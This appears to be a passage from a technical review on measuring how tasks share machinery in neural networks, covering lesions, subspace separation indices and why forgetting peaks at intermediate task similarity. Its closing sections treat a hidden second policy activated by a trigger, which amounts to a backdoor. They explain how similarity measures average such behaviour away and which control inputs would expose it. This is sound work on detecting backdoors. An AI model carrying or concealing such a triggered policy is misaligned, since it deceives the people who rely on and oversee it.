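In networks with 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues calculated the variance separately for each period of a task, such as the delay or the response. This is sensible because two tasks may share a memory but process their stimuli differently. Lesioning the resulting clusters impaired some of the network's abilities and spared others. Motifs appeared in every design they tried, but clusters of units implemented them only when activations could not be negative.

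That condition does not fully explain the effect of the activation function. The rectified tanh in Yang and colleagues' networks is never negative, yet it usually produced only two clusters. Leveling off does not seem to be decisive either. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) compared networks with ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function, which is never negative and levels off at both ends. On two simple tasks, the sigmoid networks' activity resembled that of the ReLU networks, while the tanh networks behaved differently. However, this comparison was about how activity develops within a task, not whether units form clusters across tasks.

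### Lesions and double dissociation

Activity can vary during a task without affecting the outcome. If A needs +1 on unit 2 and B needs −1, joint training sets the unit's output weight to zero. The unit is then active on both tasks but has no influence on either. A lesion, which sets the unit's activation to zero, distinguishes this case from others with the same FTV:

| How the network learned | Weight on unit 2 | Change in A's loss after lesioning unit 2 | Change in B's loss |
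|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly, both tasks need +1 | +1 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Jointly, A needs +1 and B needs −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First A, then B, with the same conflict | −1 | −0.54 | +0.18 |

In the last row, the lesion improves performance on task A because a silenced unit does less harm than one with the wrong sign. A lesion can therefore reveal a conflict that task variance misses.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, give a more realistic example of activity that a network does not use. They trained ten recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. A single direction in the networks' activity predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2$ = 0.77), another did the same for color (0.76), and a third predicted the context almost perfectly. Removing any one of these directions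 at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The experiments that removed linguistic properties from BERT showed a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the network needs. Removing the context direction may have had little effect because the network receives the context signal again at every step.

Even when a lesion hurts one task and spares another, the damage may not be specific to that task. Suppose a lesion slightly degrades all of a network's computations. A difficult task might fall from 90 to 60 percent while an easy one falls from 99 to 97, which looks like specialization but only reflects difficulty. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B while another does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

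Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still overlap a lot. When A and B both need +1 on unit 2, lesioning unit 1 raises A's loss by 0.32 and leaves B's unchanged, and lesioning unit 3 does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both tasks depend on unit 2, which supplies 36 percent of the variance in each one's output. The test proves that each task needs something the other doesn't, but it can't show how much they share.

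### Separation that single units do not show

Two tasks can also be separate even if no unit is specific to either one. In the earlier example, two units have activities that are always equal on task A and always opposite on task B. Each unit varies as much on A as on B, so both have an FTV of 0, and lesioning either one damages the two tasks equally. But the sum of their activities varies only on A and the difference varies only on B, so removing the sum destroys A and leaves B intact.

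Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a test with three levels. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three parts:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The parts $z_A$ and $z_B$ are meant for the two tasks, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the units, so each part is a set of units.
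- At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may also rotate the activations, as in the example with the sum and the difference.
- At the linear level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

Each level includes the one before it. Moving from rotations to general matrices matters when the tasks' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose A's activity lies along one direction, B's lies along another, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Removing A's direction by orthogonal projection also removes 36 percent of B's variance. A general linear map can express each activation as an amount of A's direction plus an amount of B's, then set only the first amount to zero, which leaves B's activity unchanged.

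To measure the separation, Saha and colleagues set $z_A$ or $z_B$ to zero at every time step, map the activations back and test the network. Their double dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\left(0,\; \min(D_A, D_B) - \max(C_A, C_B)\right)$$

Here $D_A$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after the removal of its own part, $z_A$, and $C_A$ is the collateral fall on A after the removal of $z_B$. $D_B$ and $C_B$ are the corresponding falls on task B. The networks that judge motion or color provide a worked example:

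| Removed part | Motion accuracy | Color accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller of the two intended falls is 0.314 and the larger collateral fall is 0.036, so the index is 0.278. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so the index could not be much higher than 0.37 here. Only general linear maps reached 0.278. Rotations scored close to zero, even though the directions that best predicted motion and color were almost exactly perpendicular.

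The last row of the table is the most informative about overlap. Removing the residual lowers performance on each task by about 15 points. Both tasks therefore also depend on something that belongs to neither part, as A and B both depend on unit 2, and the index does not measure this shared dependence.

Saha and colleagues then returned to the puzzle of the tanh networks. They trained 256-unit networks to above 95 percent accuracy on each of 11 tasks like those of Yang and colleagues, and compared the basic anti task with a simple decision task. In the softplus network, 74 percent of the units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with only 30 percent in the tanh network.

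| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for the best assignment of units raised the tanh network's unit-level score only to 0.08. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random directions would be right 20 percent of the time, and a lesion that leaves only random responses would lower accuracy by 75 to 80 points. Judged against that drop, the other scores mean that the softplus network's separation is nearly complete and the tanh network's is about 60 percent complete.

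Other studies also find separate subspaces for some tasks, but shared subspaces for others. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) trained 20 networks on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks occupied largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, in which options appear one after another, occupied a subspace nearly perpendicular to theirs. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) reports shared subspaces in the brains of monkeys that switched among three related tasks.

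In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by hidden rules. The models represented rules from training and new rules in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the subspace for new rules emerged only when training included enough different rules. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, and the angle between two subspaces does not by itself predict the effect of a lesion.

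### How far a search can create the separation

A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable parameters and a general linear map has 65,536. With that many parameters, the method might be able to produce a separation that means little. Saha and colleagues also made a separation easier to find by starting from the FTV ranking of the units, training $Q$ so that each part alone contained enough information for its task, and saving the versions that scored highest on an approximate measure of selective damage during training. The 0.47 for the tanh network is the best result over all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried, and they do not report how much it varies between networks.

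The final scores come from 500 trials per task that the search had not used, so the selective damage is not limited to the trials that shaped $Q$. If these new trials were also used to choose the best of several settings, that choice could still inflate the index. The inflation would probably be less than 0.1, because an accuracy measured on 500 trials has a standard error of at most about 2 points.

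If removing a subspace reliably damages one task and spares the other, then such a subspace exists, regardless of how it was found. The more serious worry is that such subspaces might exist for almost any two tasks, which would make finding one unremarkable. Two random 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost never share a direction, and an invertible linear map can make any two subspaces that share no direction orthogonal.

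In the motion and color networks, learned maps had an average DDI of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps are a weak control, since an arbitrary subspace would not be expected to match a task. The shuffled answers are a stronger control because they show that the training procedure alone does not produce selective damage.

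The best evidence that the method cannot separate just any two tasks comes from pairs that should not separate. Saha and colleagues tried the same search on a decision task and the same task with an added delay, and on two tasks that shared their core computation, only one of which required the network to ignore a channel. Even at the most favorable settings, the linear maps scored at most 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network.

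However, the low scores don't mean that these pairs overlap completely. If B consists of A plus an extra step, as when a second policy reuses the whole main behavior and adds something to it, any damage to A also damages B, and the index is zero no matter how large the extra step is. The index can show whether each task has machinery of its own, but it cannot rank pairs by how much they share.

Showing that the tanh network has no separation at the level of units is harder than showing that it has one between subspaces. One good example proves that a separation exists, but a search that finds none may have missed one. There are an enormous number of possible sets of units, and the researchers tested only two methods of choosing them.

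Saha and colleagues also applied their maps to image and language models. They separated content from style, and grammar from meaning, much better with general linear maps than by assigning units. They judged these results by whether inputs close together in a subspace shared the right property, not by lesions. The results therefore show how the models arrange information, but not whether a lesion would impair, say, grammar alone. They describe testing this as the natural next step.

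### Lesions in language models

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, did use lesions, on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that selects units by comparing their activity under two conditions. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared difficult sums with easy ones. They ranked the units by a t-statistic, the difference in average activation divided by its standard error:

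$$t_i = \frac{\bar h_i^{\,(1)} - \bar h_i^{\,(2)}}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Condition 1 is either the false-belief stories or the difficult sums. The researchers then silenced the top 1 percent of units, the bottom 1 percent or a random 1 percent, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions.

Silencing the top units did not consistently do more damage than silencing the others. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, silencing the bottom units did significantly more damage than silencing either the top units or random ones. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, silencing the units selected with arithmetic did more damage than silencing those selected with stories about beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that this way of selecting units may not find the ones a task depends on.

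The ranking helps explain the surprising result for the bottom units. The researchers describe these as the least activated units, but they have strongly negative t-values, which means their activations are higher on easy sums than on difficult ones. MATH problems may well require easy sums. Units that respond equally to both kinds of sum have t-values near zero and lie in the middle of the ranking. Activations in these layers can also be negative, so a unit that becomes strongly negative on difficult sums ends up at the bottom even though it responds to them as clearly as any unit at the top.

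Ranking by the absolute value of $t$ would avoid the second problem but not a more basic one. A contrast between difficult and easy sums removes everything the two have in common, so a unit needed for all arithmetic would not stand out. FTV has the same limitation, because a unit that two tasks use equally gets a value of 0 no matter how much they depend on it.

The arithmetic units' effect on reasoning about beliefs may reflect real overlap. The brain system that inspired the contrast is active in many kinds of difficult task, so its counterpart in a language model, if there is one, should matter for more than mathematics. But the study does not report the belief units' effect on mathematics, so readers cannot check for a double dissociation. Each test also used at most 11 models, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

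### Redundancy and collateral damage

A lesion can make a unit seem unimportant when other units carry the same signal. Suppose that $n$ units have identical activity, and the output is their average. Removing one unit reduces the output by a fraction $1/n$, and because the loss depends on the squared error, it rises by only $1/n^2$ as much as it would if all the units were removed. With ten such units, each lesion does 1 percent of the total damage, and the ten separate results add up to only 10 percent. If two tasks both relied on these units, single-unit lesions would show hardly any use by either task and hardly any overlap.

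Removing units in groups solves this problem if the groups contain all the copies. Clusters based on task variance probably help, because redundant units have similar profiles. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* lesions each cluster in turn and also tests the network with only that cluster active. Together, these tests show whether a cluster is necessary for a task and whether it is sufficient. If two clusters can each do a task alone, the network will still perform the task after losing either one, so lesioning one cluster at a time would suggest that it uses neither.

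A lesion can also exaggerate a unit's role by disturbing functions unrelated to the tasks in question. Suppose a unit always has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 1, and the rest of the network relies on this constant contribution. The unit's task variance is zero for every task, but setting its activation to zero shifts every output by 2 and, if the network was accurate before, raises every task's loss by 2. The tasks would seem to overlap heavily, even though they share only an offset. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero would do no damage.

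That replacement doesn't help when the shared function is a real computation. One of the clusters in Yang and colleagues' network was active mainly during responses and presumably generates them. A lesion there would impair many tasks at once, including some that share only the need to end in a movement. Jamaa and colleagues had their models answer every question with a single letter, so silencing units that help produce the letter would lower scores in both mathematics and reasoning about beliefs. Comparing the result with lesions of random units does not reveal this, because a random sample rarely includes those units. Adding a third task would help if it has the same form of answer but should not depend on the units that A and B share. If performance on that task drops equally, the lesion has probably damaged a general function.

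## Why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity

In several studies, learning a second task caused the most forgetting of the first when the two were moderately similar, and only mild forgetting when they were very different or nearly the same. Forgetting therefore did not simply increase with overlap, as seems natural to expect. A linear model with two weights is enough to show how this can happen.

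### Two tasks at an angle

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models that learn one task after another with no protection against forgetting. In the simplest case, the model outputs $w \cdot x$, task A's inputs all point along a unit vector $a$, and task B's all point along a unit vector $b$ at an angle $\theta$ to $a$. Some weight vector $w^*$ solves both tasks.

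Training on A corrects the weights only along $a$, so the remaining error in the weights, $r = w - w^*$, is perpendicular to $a$. Suppose that $r$ has length 1. Training on B then removes the part of $r$ that lies along $b$, which has length $\sin\theta$. The weights therefore move by $\sin\theta$ along $b$, and A's output changes by $\cos\theta$ times that amount. The squared error on A, which was zero, becomes

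$$\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

The cosine is zero at 90 degrees, where A does not depend on the weights that B changes, and the sine is zero at 0 degrees, where the network has nothing left to learn from B. The error is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.25. It is 0.03 at both 10 and 80 degrees, although the usual overlap score, $\cos^2\theta$, is 0.97 at 10 degrees and 0.03 at 80.

Real tasks involve many directions, so the relevant angles are the principal angles between the two tasks' sets of directions. Evron and colleagues prove that if one weight vector solves both tasks, learning B leaves A intact for every choice of targets only when each principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

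Doan and colleagues concluded from their NTK overlap matrix that closer alignment makes forgetting more likely. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound. In the two-direction example, the overlap matrix is the single number $\cos\theta$, which is only one of the two factors.

The position of the peak depends on the training schedule. If training alternates between A and B, the squared error on A after $n$ rounds is

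$$(\cos^2\theta)^{2n-1}\,\sin^2\theta$$

After ten rounds, the error is largest at an angle of 13 degrees, where it is only 0.019. Nearly identical tasks now have the largest error because each round removes so little of the remaining error in the weights.

Learning a chain of similar tasks can cause much more forgetting than learning any one of them. Suppose nine tasks follow A, each turned 10 degrees from the one before, so that the last is perpendicular to A. Learning the last task directly after A would cause no forgetting. Learning all nine in order leaves a squared error of $\cos^{18}(10°) = 0.76$ on A, even though one weight vector would solve all ten tasks. Evron and colleagues prove that for long enough sequences the average error on earlier tasks can come arbitrarily close to 1, its maximum in their setting. A network trained further in many small steps might therefore forget far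 more than you would predict from the overlap between its first and last tasks.

### Animals and objects

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu describe a puzzle about how task similarity affects forgetting in image classifiers. They first trained a network to distinguish two kinds of animal, such as cats and horses, or two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. The network forgot less if its second task was of the same type as the first. They then trained a network on two animals and two objects at once, followed by a second task with only animals or only objects. This time, the network forgot more about the original classes that were similar to those in the second task. For example, after a second task about objects, it forgot more about the original objects than about the animals.

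Their explanation is that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. Training only on objects doesn't teach a network to represent animals differently, so both possible second tasks are similar to its first, with animals slightly less similar. A network trained on both types has learned to separate them, so the other type is different enough to cause relatively little forgetting. The two experiments would then lie on opposite sides of the same peak in forgetting.

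To test this, the researchers added a third answer, "other", to the first task, with images from classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting, even though the two tasks of interest stayed the same. A measure of overlap computed from the data alone would not capture this effect.

They also derive a formal condition for a network whose features stay fixed while its output weights learn, as in the four-unit network. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, one gradient step on B changes the output on one of A's inputs by

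$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \left[h(x) \cdot h(x')\right] \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over B's training inputs. If A's features are perpendicular to all of B's, the output on A does not change, so forgetting requires some overlap. But overlap does not guarantee forgetting. If B has exactly the same data as A, the overlap is complete and training merely continues. The terms of the sum can also cancel, as they do in the four-unit network when both tasks need +1 on unit 2.

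Ramasesh and colleagues then varied the similarity continuously. After training a network on the first task, including the "other" category, they blended each image and label of a dissimilar second task with an image and label from the first:

$$x = \lambda x_2 + (1-\lambda)x_1, \qquad y = \lambda y_2 + (1-\lambda)y_1$$

Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of $\lambda$. It was low near $\lambda = 0$, as expected, because the second task is then almost the same as the first. The decline toward $\lambda = 1$ is more informative, because the data at $\lambda = 1$ contain nothing from the first task. But the blending changes images and labels together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two causes the peak.

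The damage was also uneven across layers. CKA fell most in the layers near the output. A changed representation can still be usable, so the researchers also reset blocks of layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output, apart from the output layer itself, significantly raised accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of layers nearest the input helped less. The network learned the second task about as well with the layers nearest the input frozen as it did when all layers could change.

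The two tasks therefore seem to share the early layers with little forgetting. An overlap score averaged over the whole network would weight these layers the same as the later ones, where most of the forgetting occurs. Even in the later layers, change does not always cause forgetting. The paper gives an example of a training method that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes there.

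### Features, readouts and re-used units

Lee and colleagues used teacher networks whose similarity they could set. Each teacher has one hidden unit, and the similarity $V$ is the cosine between the two teachers' input weights. The student has two hidden units, enough to learn both tasks perfectly, and separate output weights for each task. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity.

Transfer followed a different pattern. Just after the switch, students learned the second task faster if it was similar to the first. In the long run, students with similar tasks got stuck at a moderate error, and only those with nearly perpendicular tasks learned the second task well. A student with random starting weights would have learned it without difficulty, so training on the first task was holding the stuck students back.

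They then distinguished feature similarity from readout similarity in wider networks, where the readout is the set of weights from the hidden units to the output. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles require different features but could use the same readout. With one kind of similarity held constant, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value of the other. For a given sum of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal.

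Which pair of tasks showed the least forgetting depended on when it was measured. Peak error after the switch was lowest for tasks with perpendicular features and identical readouts, while error at the end of training was lowest when both the features and the readouts were identical. Relearning the same task with new output weights disturbs the features for a while, but they recover. A measurement shortly after the switch could therefore rank pairs of tasks differently from one taken at the end.

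In Lee and colleagues' student networks, each task has its own output weights, so the tasks can't conflict over a shared output weight as they can in the four-unit network. All the forgetting in the student networks comes from changes in the features.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for this peak. After the first task, one of the student's two units has specialized and the other is almost inactive. To learn the second task, the student can re-use the specialized unit, activate the idle one, or do some of both.

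If the tasks are identical, the student mostly re-uses the specialized unit, which is already nearly right. If they are perpendicular, it barely changes that unit and activates the idle one. At intermediate similarity, the specialized unit is useful enough that gradient descent adapts it to the second task, which makes it worse at the first. The student uses the idle unit only to reduce the remaining error.

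The measurements fit this account. Right after the switch, the specialized unit changed faster and the idle unit more slowly when the tasks were more similar. But the damage that complete re-use would do to the first task fell steadily as similarity rose. Forgetting depends on both how much re-use occurs and how much damage it does, so it peaks at intermediate similarity, much as the product of $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$ does.

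The researchers also tested a lesion measure on real images. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two-class clothing tasks from Fashion MNIST and blended the second task with the first. They defined a unit's importance as the rise in test error after they silenced it. To measure overlap, they multiplied each unit's importance for the first task by its importance for the second and summed the products.

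The overlap between the two tasks generally increased with their similarity, but forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. The lesion measure correctly showed which units the second task re-used, but not how much damage the re-use did.

The peak can disappear if the training method discourages re-use. With the strongest EWC penalty in the teacher experiments, the first task's error followed almost the same path at every level of similarity, except when the tasks were identical. The penalty holds the specialized unit in place, so the student has to learn the second task with the idle unit, however similar the tasks are.

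### When there is little room to spare

This solution requires an idle unit. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) calculate how forgetting changes as spare capacity runs out. Their linear model has $p$ weights, and each task determines the weights along $d$ directions. The second task keeps the first one's labels but randomly rotates its inputs within a subspace containing a fraction $\alpha$ of all dimensions. The tasks are identical when $\alpha = 0$, and the rotation affects every dimension when $\alpha = 1$.

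If $d$ is a tiny fraction of $p$, the worst-case expected forgetting is

$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$$

which peaks at $\alpha = 0.5$. If $d = p$, so that each task determines all the weights, it is $2\alpha$ and simply grows as the tasks become less similar. Their general formula gives the values in between for models with many weights:

| Directions each task determines ($d/p$) | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
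|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

A model with all its weights at zero would have an error of 1 on this scale. The peak appears only in the last row; even with ten times as many weights as a task determines, the least similar task is still the most harmful. Spare room does not remove all forgetting, since at $\alpha = 0.5$ the error never falls below about 0.06.

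This is compatible with the result that perpendicular tasks are safe, because a completely rotated task is not necessarily perpendicular to the original. The chance overlap of two random subspaces is $d/p$, the fraction of directions that each task determines. This overlap is an intermediate 0.5 if each task determines half of the directions, but only 0.01 if each determines 1 percent. The two analyses differ because unrelated tasks can be nearly perpendicular only in a model with many more directions than each task determines.

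Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks, using the same kind of task as Kirkpatrick and colleagues, handwritten digits with a shuffled square in the middle of the image. In networks 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in a 28-pixel-wide image. They then reduced the networks' width to 20 units for digits and 40 for a similar set of letters, which was still enough to learn a single task. The peak became less pronounced, and completely shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

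The correlation between the output gradients for original and shuffled digits fell steadily as the square grew, while forgetting in the wide networks rose and then fell. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Fisher overlap was also lower for the larger square, so it would probably fail to predict forgetting too.

In practice, wider networks do not always forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues widened three kinds of image classifier and found that accuracy on each task improved, but the percentage of accuracy lost to forgetting hardly changed. The networks may all have been large enough already. They also had a separate output layer for each task, unlike the standard shuffled-digit setup.

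### People, networks and mazes

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and networks a rule-based task A, then a task B, then A again. When the tasks were similar, both benefited more from A while learning B, but also showed more interference when they returned to A. The networks showed this interference because learning B reused and overwrote the representations they had learned for A. Some people showed both better transfer and more interference than others. The researchers call them "lumpers", as opposed to "splitters".

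*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) uses the same design. Each task links six plants to positions on a circular dial, and a rule connects a plant's position in one season with its position in another. Interference is the extent to which answers follow task B's rule on the return to task A.

Under that definition, there would be no harm to measure if the two rules were identical, because following B's rule would produce correct answers. Greater interference between similar tasks is therefore compatible with a peak at intermediate similarity, as long as the similar tasks still differ.

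*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* compared brains with a neural network and separately varied the dimensions that two tasks depended on and the structure of the tasks. Structure made a difference only when the tasks shared dimensions. When the dimensions were perpendicular, the network did equally well whether the structures were the same or different. When the dimensions were identical, it learned faster if the structures were similar. Interference occurred when the dimensions were similar but not identical.

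Graham's (2023) master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found that similarity had no statistically significant effect on forgetting in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Graham trained agents to cross a maze-like network of paths, retrained them on an altered network and then tested them on the original, with 100 trials at each of three network sizes. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher for the most and least similar networks than for those in between.

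This is weak evidence against the peak. Some degrees of similarity were rare in the sample, and the results varied widely, with some agents taking thousands of extra steps. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved on the first maze would count as having forgotten it. More fundamentally, the agents used a table that stored a separate value for each action at each place in the maze. They had no hidden units to adapt or leave alone, so the mechanism in *Maslow's Hammer* could not operate.

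### Shared features and agreement of targets

The derivation of $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$ assumes that similar inputs need similar answers. The remaining error in the weights has length 1 at every angle, so the change that B requires shrinks to zero as B's inputs approach A's.

Dropping this assumption changes the result. Let A require the output 1 on input $a$, and let training start with all weights at zero. After the network has learned A, its output on B's input $b$ is $\cos\theta$. If B requires the output $y_B$, learning B changes the weights by $y_B - \cos\theta$ along $b$, and the squared error on A becomes

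$$\cos^2\theta\,(y_B - \cos\theta)^2$$

| Angle | Overlap ($\cos^2\theta$) | Error on A if B requires 1 | Error on A if B requires −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If task B requires the same answer as task A, forgetting peaks at 60 degrees. If it requires the opposite answer, forgetting increases with overlap until the angle reaches 0 degrees. The intuition that more overlap means more interference is therefore correct for tasks whose targets conflict.

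The four-unit network shows the same dependence. Its principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so Evron and colleagues' theorem rules out forgetting if both tasks require +1 on unit 2. If they require opposite weights on that unit, no single set of weights solves both tasks, so the theorem does not apply, and task A's loss rises by 0.72.

Predicting forgetting therefore requires at least two numbers. One measures how much the second task uses the features the first depends on. The other measures how much the second task's targets differ from what the network already produces on those shared features.

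The second number is only part of the network's loss on B before it learns B. In the four-unit network, this loss is 0.32 even when the tasks agree, all of it from unit 3, which A never uses. When the tasks conflict, the loss is 1.04, and only the additional 0.72, which comes from unit 2, predicts the damage.

Fisher overlap, principal angles and task variance estimate only the first number. The dot product of the two tasks' loss gradients reflects both numbers until the network has learned task A perfectly. Neither number measures competition for free units.

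### From sequential to joint training

Much of the forgetting in these studies occurs because training on B does nothing to preserve performance on A. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, note that standard deep networks learn better when tasks are trained together, whereas people learn better one task at a time. Results from sequential training may therefore overstate how much two tasks interfere in a network that learned them jointly.

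In the two-direction example, joint training removes the peak. If $a$ and $b$ differ even slightly, some weight vector gives the required outputs on both, so neither task has to perform worse. The only exception is at 0 degrees with opposite targets, where no weight vector fits both tasks and joint training leaves each with a squared error of 1.

Very small angles are still a problem in practice. A weight vector that gives 1 on $a$ and −1 on $b$ must have length at least $1/\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 3.9 at 30 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. Gradient descent would also take nearly 900 times as long to separate the two inputs at 1 degree as at 30. With limited training or a penalty on large weights, nearly identical inputs with opposite targets will still interfere. In joint training, the two numbers still matter, but interference increases steadily with overlap when the targets conflict and is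 absent when they agree.

This conclusion may not hold for a network that already knows one of the tasks. In *Maslow's Hammer*, the student kept training on examples of the first task while it learned the second. This worked very well for identical and perpendicular tasks, but tasks of intermediate similarity remained difficult even when each made up half of the training. Over part of that range, EWC protected the first task better than mixed training did.

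At intermediate similarity, a student reset to random weights before training on the same mixture did better on both tasks than one that started from the first task's solution, so that starting point was part of the problem. Adding a second policy to a finished model by training on a mixture of old and new examples also starts from an existing solution, so forgetting could still peak at intermediate similarity.

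A trigger affects the first number because it makes otherwise identical inputs differ. Suppose the trigger adds a feature that is perpendicular to the ordinary input and equally strong. The angle between ordinary and triggered inputs is then 45 degrees, and a weight vector of length 2.2 can produce an output of 1 without the trigger and −1 with it. If the feature is only a tenth as strong, the angle is 6 degrees and the weight vector must have length 20 for the same outputs.

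## Choosing inputs for a behavior that appears only under a trigger

Fisher information, gradients, CKA, probes and task variance summarize what a network does on a set of reference inputs, so a behavior that never occurs on those inputs has no effect on the score. This problem is easy to avoid for two ordinary tasks, because examples of both are available. A second policy that appears only under a trigger might not occur once in a million ordinary inputs. Even a reference set with a few triggered inputs can give almost the same score as one with none.

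### How an average hides a rare behavior

In the four-unit network, let task A be the main behavior and task B the second policy, and suppose that 0.1 percent of the reference inputs contain the trigger. The Fisher diagonal of this mixture is

$$0.999\,(0.64,\,0.36,\,0,\,0) + 0.001\,(0,\,0.36,\,0.64,\,0) = (0.63936,\,0.36,\,0.00064,\,0)$$

Its overlap with task A alone is $0.64\sqrt{0.999} + 0.36 = 0.9997$, so the second policy appears to be absent. Computing the Fisher information from triggered inputs alone gives an overlap with A of 0.36. Separating the triggered inputs works better than adding more of them to the mixture, because the overlap is still 0.81 even when they make up half of it.

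If the trigger appears in 0.1 percent of inputs, a sample of 1,000 reference inputs also has a 37 percent chance of containing no triggered inputs. Other measures may react more strongly when the sample does contain some. CKA, for instance, can fall sharply if the trigger moves the representations of a small subset of inputs far enough.

The opposite mistake does more harm. Suppose a researcher separates the two sets, but 1 percent of the supposedly ordinary inputs contain the trigger. The overlap is then 0.36 + √(0.0064 × 0.64) = 0.42 instead of 0.36, because the square root gives a lot of weight to slight use of unit 3 in the ordinary set when the other set uses that unit heavily.

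The choice of ordinary inputs matters too. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. For every two datasets, it correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). At that correlation, scores on one dataset account for about 57 percent of the variation in scores on another. Scores in the middle of the range varied most across datasets, and scores on medical images and pictures of aircraft correlated weakly with those on almost every other dataset.

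These comparisons were between different models, and the study didn't treat any of them as having a planted trigger. But they show how much a similarity score can change because of subject matter alone. If the triggered prompts are mostly about programming and the ordinary ones are mostly about cooking, part of any difference between them will come from the topic.

### Control inputs

Even with the topic held constant, a trigger changes several things at once. It adds text to the prompt, the network recognizes it, and the network then behaves differently. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to any added text, one that responds to text resembling the trigger, one that responds only to the exact trigger, and one that is active whenever the network carries out the second behavior. Five sets of inputs would activate them as follows:

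| Inputs | Added text | Trigger-like text | Exact trigger | Second behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same prompt with an inert string | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same prompt with a near miss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open request for the behavior | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same prompt with the trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing only triggered and ordinary prompts would assign all four units to the second policy. The inert string, which should be as long as the trigger, identifies the unit that responds to any added text. A near miss, such as the trigger with one word changed, also identifies the unit that responds to text resembling the trigger.

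Without the open requests, the remaining two units would be indistinguishable, because both are active only on triggered prompts. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in capacity, because the behavior may take up far more of the network than the detector does.

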